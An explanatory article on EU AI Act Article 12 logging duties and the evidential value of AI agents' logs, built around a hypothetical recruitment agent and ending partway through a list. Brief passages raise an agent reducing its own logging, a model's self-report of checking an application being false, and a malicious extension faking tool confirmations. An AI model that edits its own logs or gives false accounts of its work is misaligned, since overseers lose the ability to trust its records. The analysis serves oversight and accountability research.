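# Event Logs under Article 12 of the EU AI Act and Whether They Can Be Trusted as Evidence

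## What EU law requires high-risk AI systems to record

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Article 12 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic event recording, so that people can later reconstruct how a system was functioning at a given time. The stored entries are called a log, and the ability to reconstruct the system's behavior from them is called traceability. Logs matter most after something has gone wrong, when the people involved disagree about what happened. Their value as evidence then depends partly on what software wrote them, and in many AI systems that software is closely tied to the system whose conduct is in dispute.

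The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and places its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. Most AI systems fall into neither group. The European Commission cites an estimate from the drafting period that 85% of systems would face no requirements. Two annexes define the high-risk class. Annex III lists specific uses in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

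Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act, including these definitions, as revised in July 2026. In hiring, the provider is typically a software company and the deployer an employer, but an employer that builds a tool for its own use is both.

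Many newer AI systems are agents, which use tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code, over many steps. An agent contains a model, which produces text, including requests to use a tool. More ordinary software, called the harness, passes messages between the model and its tools, carries out the requests and usually writes the log. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers one unnecessary because the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model already cover agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

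In a hypothetical case, an employer buys a recruitment agent from a software company. In one day, the agent scores 200 job applications and sends 60 rejection emails through the employer's mail service. The harness is supposed to write one log entry for each score and each email, but that evening the log holds 200 entries for scores and 59 for rejections. One applicant has therefore received a rejection that is missing from the log. The log doesn't show whether the harness failed to write the entry, somebody deleted it, or the email left by a route that the harness didn't cover. Annex III lists screening job applications as a high-risk use in the area of employment, so the agent is a high-risk system and Article 12 applies to it.

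### The text of Article 12

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the full text of the provision, which has three paragraphs. The first requires a high-risk system to "technically allow" for automatic logging of events throughout its lifetime. This requirement applies to the system, and Article 16(a) makes providers responsible for ensuring that their high-risk systems meet it and the Act's other technical requirements.

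"Technically allow" describes a capability. Read literally, the first paragraph could be satisfied by a system with a working log function even if the deployer switches the function off. Other provisions weigh against that reading, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, and the retention duties in Articles 19 and 26 would have little point if no logs existed. Still, the first paragraph does not oblige anyone to record any particular event. The recruitment agent clearly allows for automatic recording, since it produced 259 entries in a day. Whether the missing 260th entry puts its provider in breach is harder to answer and depends on the second paragraph.

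Article 12 makes no exception for high-risk systems that cannot feasibly keep automatic logs. A provider that cannot make its system keep them cannot lawfully sell it once the duty applies. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents while they run, misreads the word "technically" when it says the Act requires automatic logs only as far as they are technically feasible. The phrase about the system's lifetime rules out a log function that works only during testing or a pilot, but it does not set how long each entry must be kept. The retention rules cover that.

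The second paragraph sets the aim, which is a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The Act defines intended purpose by reference to what the provider has specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the provider has a good deal of influence over how much traceability it owes. Logging must then enable the recording of events relevant for three purposes:

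- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- facilitating the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, under Article 72;
- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer, under Article 26(5).

A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the employer reconfigured the recruitment agent to pick staff for dismissal, that would probably count. The change would trigger a new assessment, and the employer would take on a provider's duties. A log of configuration changes is therefore a way to find out when legal responsibility has moved.

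An event's relevance depends on these purposes, and the article does not list the relevant events. The purposes seem to imply that a recruitment agent's rejection emails should be logged, because an employer can hardly monitor the agent without knowing whom it rejected. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that the Act does not specify a session log for agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the broader point that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and oversight, and leaves the architecture to the provider. Article 12 therefore does not settle which component should write the log, or whether the AI system may be able to influence that component. Draft European standards give more detail about events and logs.

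Recital 71, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasoning behind Article 12. As quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which applies the Act to language models in hiring, the recital links comprehensible information about a system to traceability, compliance checks and monitoring in use. It treats logs and technical documentation together, although they contain different information. Technical documentation describes how the provider designed and tested the system, while logs record what happened when it ran.

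Only the third paragraph of Article 12 prescribes content, and it does so for a single kind of system, remote biometric identification. Such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a reference database. Its log must provide at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked its input;
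- the input data for which the search produced a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

The last item reflects a safeguard in Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The third item covers only input that led to a match, so the minimum record need not include a face that the system wrongly failed to match. An investigator could therefore use such a log to examine false matches far more easily than missed ones. The list is still the most definite part of Article 12, and the Act has nothing comparable for recruitment, credit scoring or any other high-risk use.

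### Where the log goes next

Article 12 is one of several provisions that concern logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that writers on agent security often confuse it with Article 13. Article 13 is about transparency towards deployers, but its point 3(f) requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms in the system that let deployers properly collect, store and interpret logs. For the recruitment agent, the instructions might explain where the harness stores log entries and what each field means. Without that information, an employer could have a complete log and be unable to interpret it.

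Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. By contrast, Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority that opens a case in the third year could therefore learn how the recruitment agent's logging was meant to work, but find that the provider and deployer had lawfully deleted the log for the day in question.

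Both retention duties cover only logs under the party's own control. If the recruitment agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably holds the log; if it runs on the employer's machines, the employer does. In some arrangements, each holds a part. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes verifiable records for agents on personal computers, objects that Article 12 assumes a central provider, whereas only the user controls the log when an agent runs on the user's own hardware. This objection has less force for purely private use, because the Act does not treat private users as deployers. But a small firm that runs a recruitment agent on its own machines is a deployer, and Article 26(6) applies to it directly. In both cases, the party holding the log may also be the one with the most to lose from it.

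During use, the deployer must monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer with reason to think that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) without undue delay, and must suspend use. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An employer that monitored its recruitment agent only through the log would see 59 rejections and nothing unusual about that number.

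Monitoring differs from the human oversight that Article 14 requires, under which people must be able to understand a system, override its output and stop it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support oversight if its entries lack the meaning and relations a reviewer needs to reach a finding. For example, a list of 59 message identifiers with no link to the scores that prompted the messages would record events but would not help anyone decide whether a rejection was justified.

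The provider has its own monitoring duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, its post-market monitoring system must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how the AI system performs throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes its interactions with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Logs are an obvious candidate, though Article 72 does not name them. The article also allows data from outside the system, such as complaints from rejected applicants.

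Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority, upon a reasoned request, access to the automatically generated logs under the provider's control. Article 26 has no equivalent provision for deployers, but they have a general duty to cooperate with the authorities. In some cases the supervisor is the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and the July 2026 revision spelled out stronger powers for those cases. The Office may order an operator to retain data and documents. It may also enter the operator's premises, copy its records and seal them during an inspection. An operator can be fined for giving the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. These powers apply only to existing records, so they could not restore the sixtieth entry if the harness never wrote it.

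Serious incidents bring the log into an investigation. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A discriminatory rejection could fall into the last group. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines for the provider's report, which run from the moment the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

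| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

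After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, and until it has informed them, it may not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves the system as evidence but does not mention the log. The rule could well cover a change to the harness if the harness is part of the system. The provider is the first to investigate, and it would examine its own product largely through that product's records.

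### Outside checks and fines

Before sale, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that its system meets the requirements, including Article 12. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the type of system determines whether anyone outside the company takes part. For Annex III areas 2 to 8, which include employment, education and law enforcement, providers use internal control, which involves no outside body. They verify their own quality management system and examine their own technical documentation, following the steps in the annex that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The maker of the recruitment agent therefore certifies its own logging. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

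For biometric systems, the first Annex III area, a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (official European standards that support the law) may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The provider must use a notified body if it has not fully applied those standards, or if neither such standards nor equivalent specifications exist. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out. For systems under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. That procedure often involves a notified body, but some product laws let a manufacturer do its own assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The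 manufacturer keeps this option if it has also covered the AI requirements with harmonised standards or common specifications.

A breach of the logging duties can lead to a fine. Under the fourth paragraph of *Article 99*, providers that breach Article 16 and deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to EUR 15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 16 covers both the ability to log and the retention of logs. For small and medium-sized firms, and since July 2026 also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower figure. In its account of the logging rules, *Right to History* mistakenly gives the maximum as EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover, which the third paragraph of *Article 99* reserves for the prohibited practices in Article 5.

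### Dates and the 2026 amendment

None of the high-risk logging duties applies yet. The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these to **2 December 2027** for Annex III systems and **2 August 2028** for Annex I systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Preprints from before the amendment, such as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* and *Right to History*, give the original August 2026 date. *Agentic process evidence* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a widely used online copy of the text, give the current dates.

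The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19, 21 or 26, so what a log must enable, how long the parties must keep it and who may demand it are the same as in 2024. One paragraph of Article 72 changed, and the Commission must now publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027 instead of laying down a binding template. The text of Article 73 is unchanged, but a new paragraph in Article 75 redirects some incident reports to the AI Office. It covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. It also covers systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Reports about the recruitment agent would go to the AI Office if its seller had trained the model itself,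 and normally to a national authority if the seller had built the agent on another company's model.

The reporting duty in Article 73 also has a different starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives as 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. That date has passed, but the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. On a plain reading, the duty applies to few systems, if any, before December 2027.

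Some regulated products may face lighter logging duties. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Article 12 and the provider's duties to keep logs and give authorities access to them. The power covers only systems that are high-risk because of Annex I. The Commission may use it only if a product law in Section A of that annex already gives equivalent or higher protection on the point concerned, and if the limit does not lower the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must specify the systems, the requirements and the extent of each limit in delegated acts by 2 August 2027. A medical device maker might then follow the record-keeping rules of medical device law in place of parts of Article 12. The power does not cover the deployer's duty to keep logs under Article 26.

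The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, whose products are exempt from most of the Act, including Article 12. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for AI to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on log retention, monitoring and incident reports.

A transitional rule may matter more in practice than any of these changes. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before its starting date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold a single unit before the starting date may keep selling the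 same type and model without new obligations. A recruitment agent first sold to a private employer in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 12 for as long as its design remained the same. It is uncertain how long that would be, because providers of agents often replace the underlying model, and the amendment does not settle whether a new model inside the same harness is a significant change of design.

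## What counts as an event and when a record is detailed enough

Article 12 does not define "event" or "traceability", but two draft technical standards do. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, directly supports Article 12. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard for AI system logging.

Standards bodies sell their texts, so the public can read only parts of either draft for free. The standards retailer iTeh offers a sample of each. iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework* contains part of the European draft of May 2026, and iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* contains part of the ISO draft of November 2025. The European sample covers the definitions, the concept of an event (clause 5.1) and the start of the general principles (5.2). It ends in the first row of a table of traceability levels. The ISO sample runs from the introduction to the opening of clause 6.2, on traceability.

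The free European sample omits the clauses on which events to log. It also omits clause 5.4.3, "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", which anyone who doubts a log would want to read first. That clause is probably no more than a few paragraphs long, because the contents list puts it on the same page as the headings before and after it.

### Events, logs and traceability

The European draft defines an event as a change of state of any type, or a change in a particular set of circumstances, over time. A note adds that an expected change also counts as an event if it does not occur. The term therefore covers a rejection email leaving the employer's mail service, the service refusing to send it, and a recruiter failing to review it. The draft's examples are mostly technical, such as changes in sensor readings, computing resources, prediction accuracy or security status.

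It is harder to log that something did not happen than that it did. Software usually writes an entry when something happens, so somebody must specify what should happen, and by when, before the software can record that it did not. If the recruitment agent's provider sets a rule that a recruiter must approve each rejection, the harness can write an entry whenever a rejection email goes out without approval. Without such a rule, nothing in the log shows that an approval was missing.

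Under the ISO draft, a log stores information on AI system events and is made up of entries. An entry can contain a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. For example, an entry might give the time 14:02, the scoring module, the code "application scored", the application number and a score of 41 out of 100. The draft also counts notes that users or auditors write by hand as entries, whereas Article 12 concerns automatic recording.

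The European draft defines traceability in general as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For Article 12, it adds that automatic logs must let people reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if a competent authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

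That test is fairly narrow. Suppose the recruitment agent is exactly the version the provider sold, and the employer uses it only to screen applications, but it rejects a qualified applicant after misreading a date. A log could pass the test without helping anyone find the mistake. The test also mentions only authorities and providers, although Article 12's purposes include monitoring by the deployer. The draft's general principles repeat all the purposes in Article 12, so the definition does not by itself limit what a provider must log.

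Logging differs from monitoring, which the ISO draft defines as ongoing observation and assessment of a system's behaviour, outputs and context. A log can go unread for six months, but monitoring requires a person or a tool to examine what is happening. An employer may monitor the agent through its log, and an automated alert about unusual scores may create a new log entry.

Under the ISO draft, technical documentation must, as applicable, justify the criteria for choosing events and the accuracy of timestamps, and specify how the system handles logging failures such as a full log memory. An investigator needs this information to interpret a gap in the log. If the documentation states that the harness drops new entries when its memory is full, the investigator can check that as one possible innocent explanation for the missing sixtieth rejection.

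A log entry need not give the reasons for an output. The entry with the score of 41 records the result but not what in the application led to it. The agent's model may also write a justification for the score, which the harness can log. That entry is evidence that the model wrote the justification, but not that the justification correctly describes how the score came about.

### How the drafts could become a route to compliance

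Standards are voluntary, but following a harmonised standard can bring a legal advantage. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, point to Article 40, under which such standards create a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The maker of the recruitment agent could then rely on the logging standard instead of arguing from the general wording of Article 12. The presumption would concern the system's capabilities, not the accuracy of any particular log.

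One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has already gone through this process. It was the first standard published in support of the Act, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an article by CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that are also developing the logging standard. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

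Work on logging is split between an international standard and a European one. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation, and the European standard connects it to the Act through an annex that maps its clauses to legal requirements. The split follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and its European counterpart CEN avoid developing the same standard twice. The European draft's requirements incorporate content from other documents, including ISO/IEC 24970 and a draft on risk management. A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards institute, DIN, issued it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

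Neither logging standard appears to have been published by early December 2026. Smith reported in June that the ISO text was at the final draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still lists the German version as a project. The European draft went out to national standards bodies on 28 May 2026 for enquiry, a round of comments and voting. The Serbian institute's page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 27 July as the closing date. iTeh lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date of the European standard, about six months before the logging duties begin for Annex III systems. The Commission would still have to cite the standard before the presumption could apply.

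On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How providers choose what to log

No system can record every change of state, so a provider has to choose which ones to record. The ISO draft requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant events to log. An event can be left out of the log at any of these steps. The recruitment agent might never check whether it has misread a date, or it might detect an unreadable date and then treat it as too minor to log.

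Under the European draft, logs record events according to criteria that the provider defines in advance, so they reflect what the provider expected to matter. According to the ISO draft's introduction, however, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and relevance can change later. The European draft includes a subclause on continually reassessing which events to log, which suggests that its drafters saw the same problem.

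The ISO introduction also notes that it is "often unclear whether AI systems can adapt their logging practices themselves", or whether people must reconfigure them. It raises this as a consideration for auditability, transparency and long-term oversight. If the recruitment agent can change its own settings to log less detail and save storage, an entry may be missing because of something the agent did. As introductory text, the remark imposes no requirement. A later clause covers monitoring the logging component for anomalies, but the free sample does not include its text.

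The ISO draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- operation, which includes software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, user requests and the outcomes of those requests;
- automated monitoring, which includes detecting unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain and model drift (a change in a model's performance over time);
- human oversight, which iTeh's overview describes as manual interventions and audits.

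The recruitment agent could produce entries under all of these categories. An employer's request to score an application is an operational trigger. A tool that finds older applicants receiving lower scores is automated monitoring, and a recruiter who reverses a rejection is exercising human oversight. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it is harder to classify, because nothing has gone wrong technically and the recruiter has not intervened.

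VDE, a German technical association, summarises the ISO draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), including the clauses beyond the free sample. According to VDE, logs must record details of errors, such as codes, messages and severity, and how the system handled them, including retries, escalation and recovery. They must also contain context such as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Going by this summary, the required information seems better suited to investigating a crashed mail service than an unjustified rejection, because an agent can reject the wrong person without producing an error code.

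The amount of detail required also depends on the possible harm. The European draft requires the provider to determine a level of traceability by examining each hazardous situation it has identified. These are circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a potential source of harm. Harm includes psychological, social or economic interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected is unaware of it. A discriminatory rejection would therefore count even if the applicant never suspected it.

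Under the first row of the draft's table, if any of the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed. A lost job opportunity is arguably irreversible once the employer has hired someone else. If a pattern of discrimination becomes visible only after a year, the draft would require logs to be kept longer than the Act's six-month minimum. Privacy, however, is a reason to keep logs for less time. VDE reports that the ISO draft reserves long-term storage for logs that are required for regulatory or legal purposes.

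The ISO draft requires logs to let people trace links between events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider could therefore argue that its log need not link each rejection email to the score behind it, although that link is essential for reviewing an individual case. The draft also recommends timestamps but does not require them.

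### When an accurate log cannot answer the question

Even if the recruitment agent's log were accurate and complete, with 200 scores and all 60 rejections, the employer might still be unable to tell whether a recruiter had reviewed any of the rejections. The European draft calls the combination of accuracy and completeness "integrity", a broader use of the word than in cryptography.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs typically record system-level events, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, but miss many serious failures in high-risk work that people and AI share. These failures arise in the interaction between them. Roles may be unclear, a person may delegate too much or fail to exercise oversight, or a misunderstanding may go uncorrected. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and considers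 ordinary system logs insufficient for conformity with Article 12 in such workflows.

Its proposed schema would add entries for:

- transfers of authority between people and the system;
- the system's declared role and the role it plays in practice;
- points at which a person is supposed to exercise oversight;
- signs of whether the person and the system understand each other, and attempts to repair misunderstandings;
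- who owns the final decision.

The entry on roles would be particularly useful in hiring. An employer may say that its agent only makes recommendations, while its recruiters accept every one. A system log would contain the recommendations and the emails, but might not show that the agent was in effect making the decisions.

The paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot. These cases show what the extra entries could reveal, but not how often existing logs miss such failures or whether staff would fill in the additional fields reliably.

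The legal part of the argument is also open to question. Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend the same minimum for every system. In the paper's favour, Article 12 is meant to enable deployers to monitor their systems, and this arguably includes checking whether recruiters review the agent's results. The European draft's definition of an event allows this reading, since a required review that never took place is an expected change that did not occur. Whether the system must log the missed review depends on the criteria the provider has chosen.

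*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* starts from the question an investigator wants to answer. It considers yes-or-no questions of fact about particular events and their relations, which it calls determinations. A record *E* answers such a question *D* if there is a procedure *f* such that *f*(*E*) gives the correct answer to *D* in every case within the question's scope.

A record cannot be used to answer a question if two cases with different answers would leave the same record. Suppose that in one case a recruiter reads and approves a rejection, and in another the agent sends it unreviewed. If the log contains only the score, the email and their times, the two records could be identical. Any procedure for determining from the log whether a person reviewed the rejection would then give the same answer for both cases and be wrong about one of them.

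Under the paper's evidentiary-adequacy criterion, a record must contain a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legally relevant category, and the relation between events on which the answer depends. For example, a log showing only that "a message was sent" cannot establish whether protected data left a company, because it shows neither that the data were of a protected kind nor that the channel led outside.

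Relations matter most when each action is harmless on its own. In the paper's main scenario, one agent is allowed to read confidential information about a company deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if information the first agent read reaches the second agent's message, and a list of separate actions cannot show that. The record needs provenance, meaning where the message's content came from. Even then, it would miss a person who read the information on one screen and typed it into another.

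The criterion is close to true by definition, because the paper begins with a bare log that lacks the information and then shows that the information is missing. In practice, investigators also know things that are not in the log. For example, an employer that knows its recruiters were at a conference all day can infer from timestamps alone that nobody reviewed the emails. The criterion is still useful as a design test, because applying it requires a provider to name the questions investigators should be able to answer from a log before deciding what to record.

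The paper also proposes an experiment to test whether the criterion is trivial. Separate groups of experts would receive an action log, an action log with provenance, or a record with both provenance and legal categories. They would all answer the same questions and could reply that the record does not contain enough information to decide. If the group with the action log did as well as the group with the full record on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The experiment had not taken place when the paper appeared in July 2026.

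For the recruitment agent, the two proposals lead to a fairly concrete list of entries:

| Question about a rejection | Entries that would help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule led to it? | The score, the pass mark in force, the agent's configuration, and a link from the score to the email | Why the application received that score |
| Why did the application receive that score? | The exact input and the model version, so that an investigator can rerun the scoring with details changed | Whether the rerun matches the original process |
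| Could a person have stopped it? | Who had authority to override the agent, when the case reached them, and when the email left | Whether they used the opportunity |
| Did a person review it? | The reviewer's identity, what the screen showed, the decision and its time | How carefully they considered the case |

Timing can make a simple approval entry much more informative. If one recruiter approved all 60 rejections in two minutes, each received about two seconds of attention, which would be strong evidence against a proper review. A ten-minute gap before an approval would prove much less, because the recruiter might have been reading the application or doing something else.

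A compliance check can easily miss these differences. Buscemi and colleagues translate the Act's requirements into practical checks. They place audit trails under human oversight and check that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions. The recruitment agent could pass this check with a log that contained nothing about the recruiter.

The evidentiary-adequacy criterion excludes discrimination and fairness, which concern patterns across many decisions. Complete entries about one rejection would not be enough to examine whether the agent disadvantaged older applicants. An investigator would need to compare many scores and know the applicants' ages, which the employer may have kept out of the log for privacy reasons.

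A detailed record can be false. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* accepts that a record can meet the paper's criterion and still be incomplete, wrongly categorised or written in bad faith. For example, if the harness marks every rejection as "reviewed by a person" by default, the log will contain a clear answer to the employer's question, but that answer will be false whenever nobody reviewed the rejection.

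## Who writes the log and how it can differ from what happened

A default entry such as "reviewed by a person" comes from the programmer who set the default, not from anyone who looked at the rejection. To judge an entry, an investigator therefore has to find out where its content came from, which may not be the component that saved it. For example, the harness may save the sentence "I have compared this application with the job requirements", even though the model composed it.

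The content of the recruitment agent's log can come from five sources:

| Source | Example | What the entry depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "Checked the application, no relevant experience" | Text that the model generated, whether or not it checked anything |
| The harness | The agent called the mail tool at 14:02 | The code that carries out tool calls |
| A separate logging component | A program on the agent's machine connected to the mail service | Code that observes the agent from outside the harness |
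| An outside service | The mail service accepted message 8817 | The service's software, and the harness's copy of its reply |
| A person | A recruiter's note, "Agree, reject" | The recruiter's attention and honesty |

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and similar agents, which run on the user's own machine and can install third-party extensions. The harness in these agents keeps a running list of messages and sends it to the model. It adds the model's output to the list, carries out any tool call in that output, adds the tool's result, and repeats until the task ends. The list therefore holds the model's statements and the tools' results in a single sequence, and so does a log copied from it.

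### Traces and testimony

A trace is a record that an event leaves through a fixed mechanism, such as the confirmation number that the mail service's software issues when it accepts a message. Testimony is a person's or system's account of an event. The mail service's confirmation and the model's statement that it checked an application can appear on adjacent lines of the log in the same format, but an investigator has to check them in different ways.

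American courts have struggled with a similar distinction. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) starts from the difference between physical and testimonial evidence. Once a witness has established that a bloodstained knife came from the defendant's bag, jurors can examine the knife themselves. Jurors who hear testimony can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because their conclusion depends on whether the source should be believed.

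Machine output does not fit neatly into either category. Roth opens with the prosecution of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado for illegally re-entering the United States. Lizarraga-Tirado said officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had taken GPS coordinates at the scene and entered them into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker on the American side. The appeals court accepted that a marker placed by hand would have been classic hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. However, it treated the automatic marker much like physical evidence, which requires authentication but no test of credibility.

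Roth finds this approach incoherent, because machine output can mislead for reasons that resemble a witness's failings. Just as a witness may be insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken about what they saw, a machine may produce falsehoods by design, give imprecise output or analyse an event wrongly. Falsehoods by design can come from a programmer's code or from machine learning, and the machine doesn't need to have a dishonest character to produce them.

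Roth also answers two objections, and both answers apply to agents. Some courts and litigants have regarded the programmer as the real witness. Roth replies that a programmer who designs a machine to report events has not seen those events. Similarly, the developers of the recruitment agent's model could not tell a court whether it read application 141. Others object that a machine cannot intend to lie. Roth replies that credibility is tested to reach accurate decisions, so the test is needed whether or not the source is capable of moral judgement.

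Traces need this scrutiny too. In Roth's scheme, even the time on a pendulum clock depends on the machine's credibility. But traces are easier to check, because an investigator can send test messages through the mail service, compare the confirmations with the deliveries, and expect the result to hold until the software changes. No mechanism like the mail service's ties the model's sentence "I checked the application" to an actual check. The model might generate it after reading the whole application, half of it or none. Tests could establish how often such sentences are false, but not which ones.

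The same log line can be a trace for one purpose and testimony for another. If the employer wants to know what the agent told the recruiter, the harness's copy of the sentence is good evidence. If the question is whether the agent checked the application, the sentence is only the model's account, and the investigator should look for an earlier tool call that opened the file. That call would show that the text reached the model, but not what the model did with it. If there was no such call and the text didn't reach the model another way, the statement that the agent checked the application is false.

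Many traces in an agent's log are also second-hand. The mail service's reply, for example, reaches the log through a tool and the harness. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious extension can replace a trusted tool with its own program. The log could then contain a confirmation that the mail service never sent.

Statements by people need the same caution. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reviewed stored transcripts of its Claude models after four incidents in cybersecurity tests. The instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The transcripts therefore contained an unintentionally false statement.

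To find similar cases, Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It worked because the addresses were traces, which the mistaken instructions had not affected. Stored logs make such a search possible, but it can only find events that left something in the transcripts.

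A recruiter who wrote "Agree, reject" can be questioned about it in court. Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that American evidence rules give litigants too little opportunity to challenge information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, including machine output. An investigator could ask the recruitment agent's model why it rejected somebody, but the reply would be a new statement generated after the event. Roth also warns, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, that algorithmic tools may seem more reliable than they are because they look objective. Readers of a log could easily mistake a model's sentence for a measurement because it has a timestamp and an entry number.

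### Five ways a record can mislead

A log can differ from what happened, or give a wrong impression of it, in several ways:

- **Omission:** an event that should be in the log is missing.
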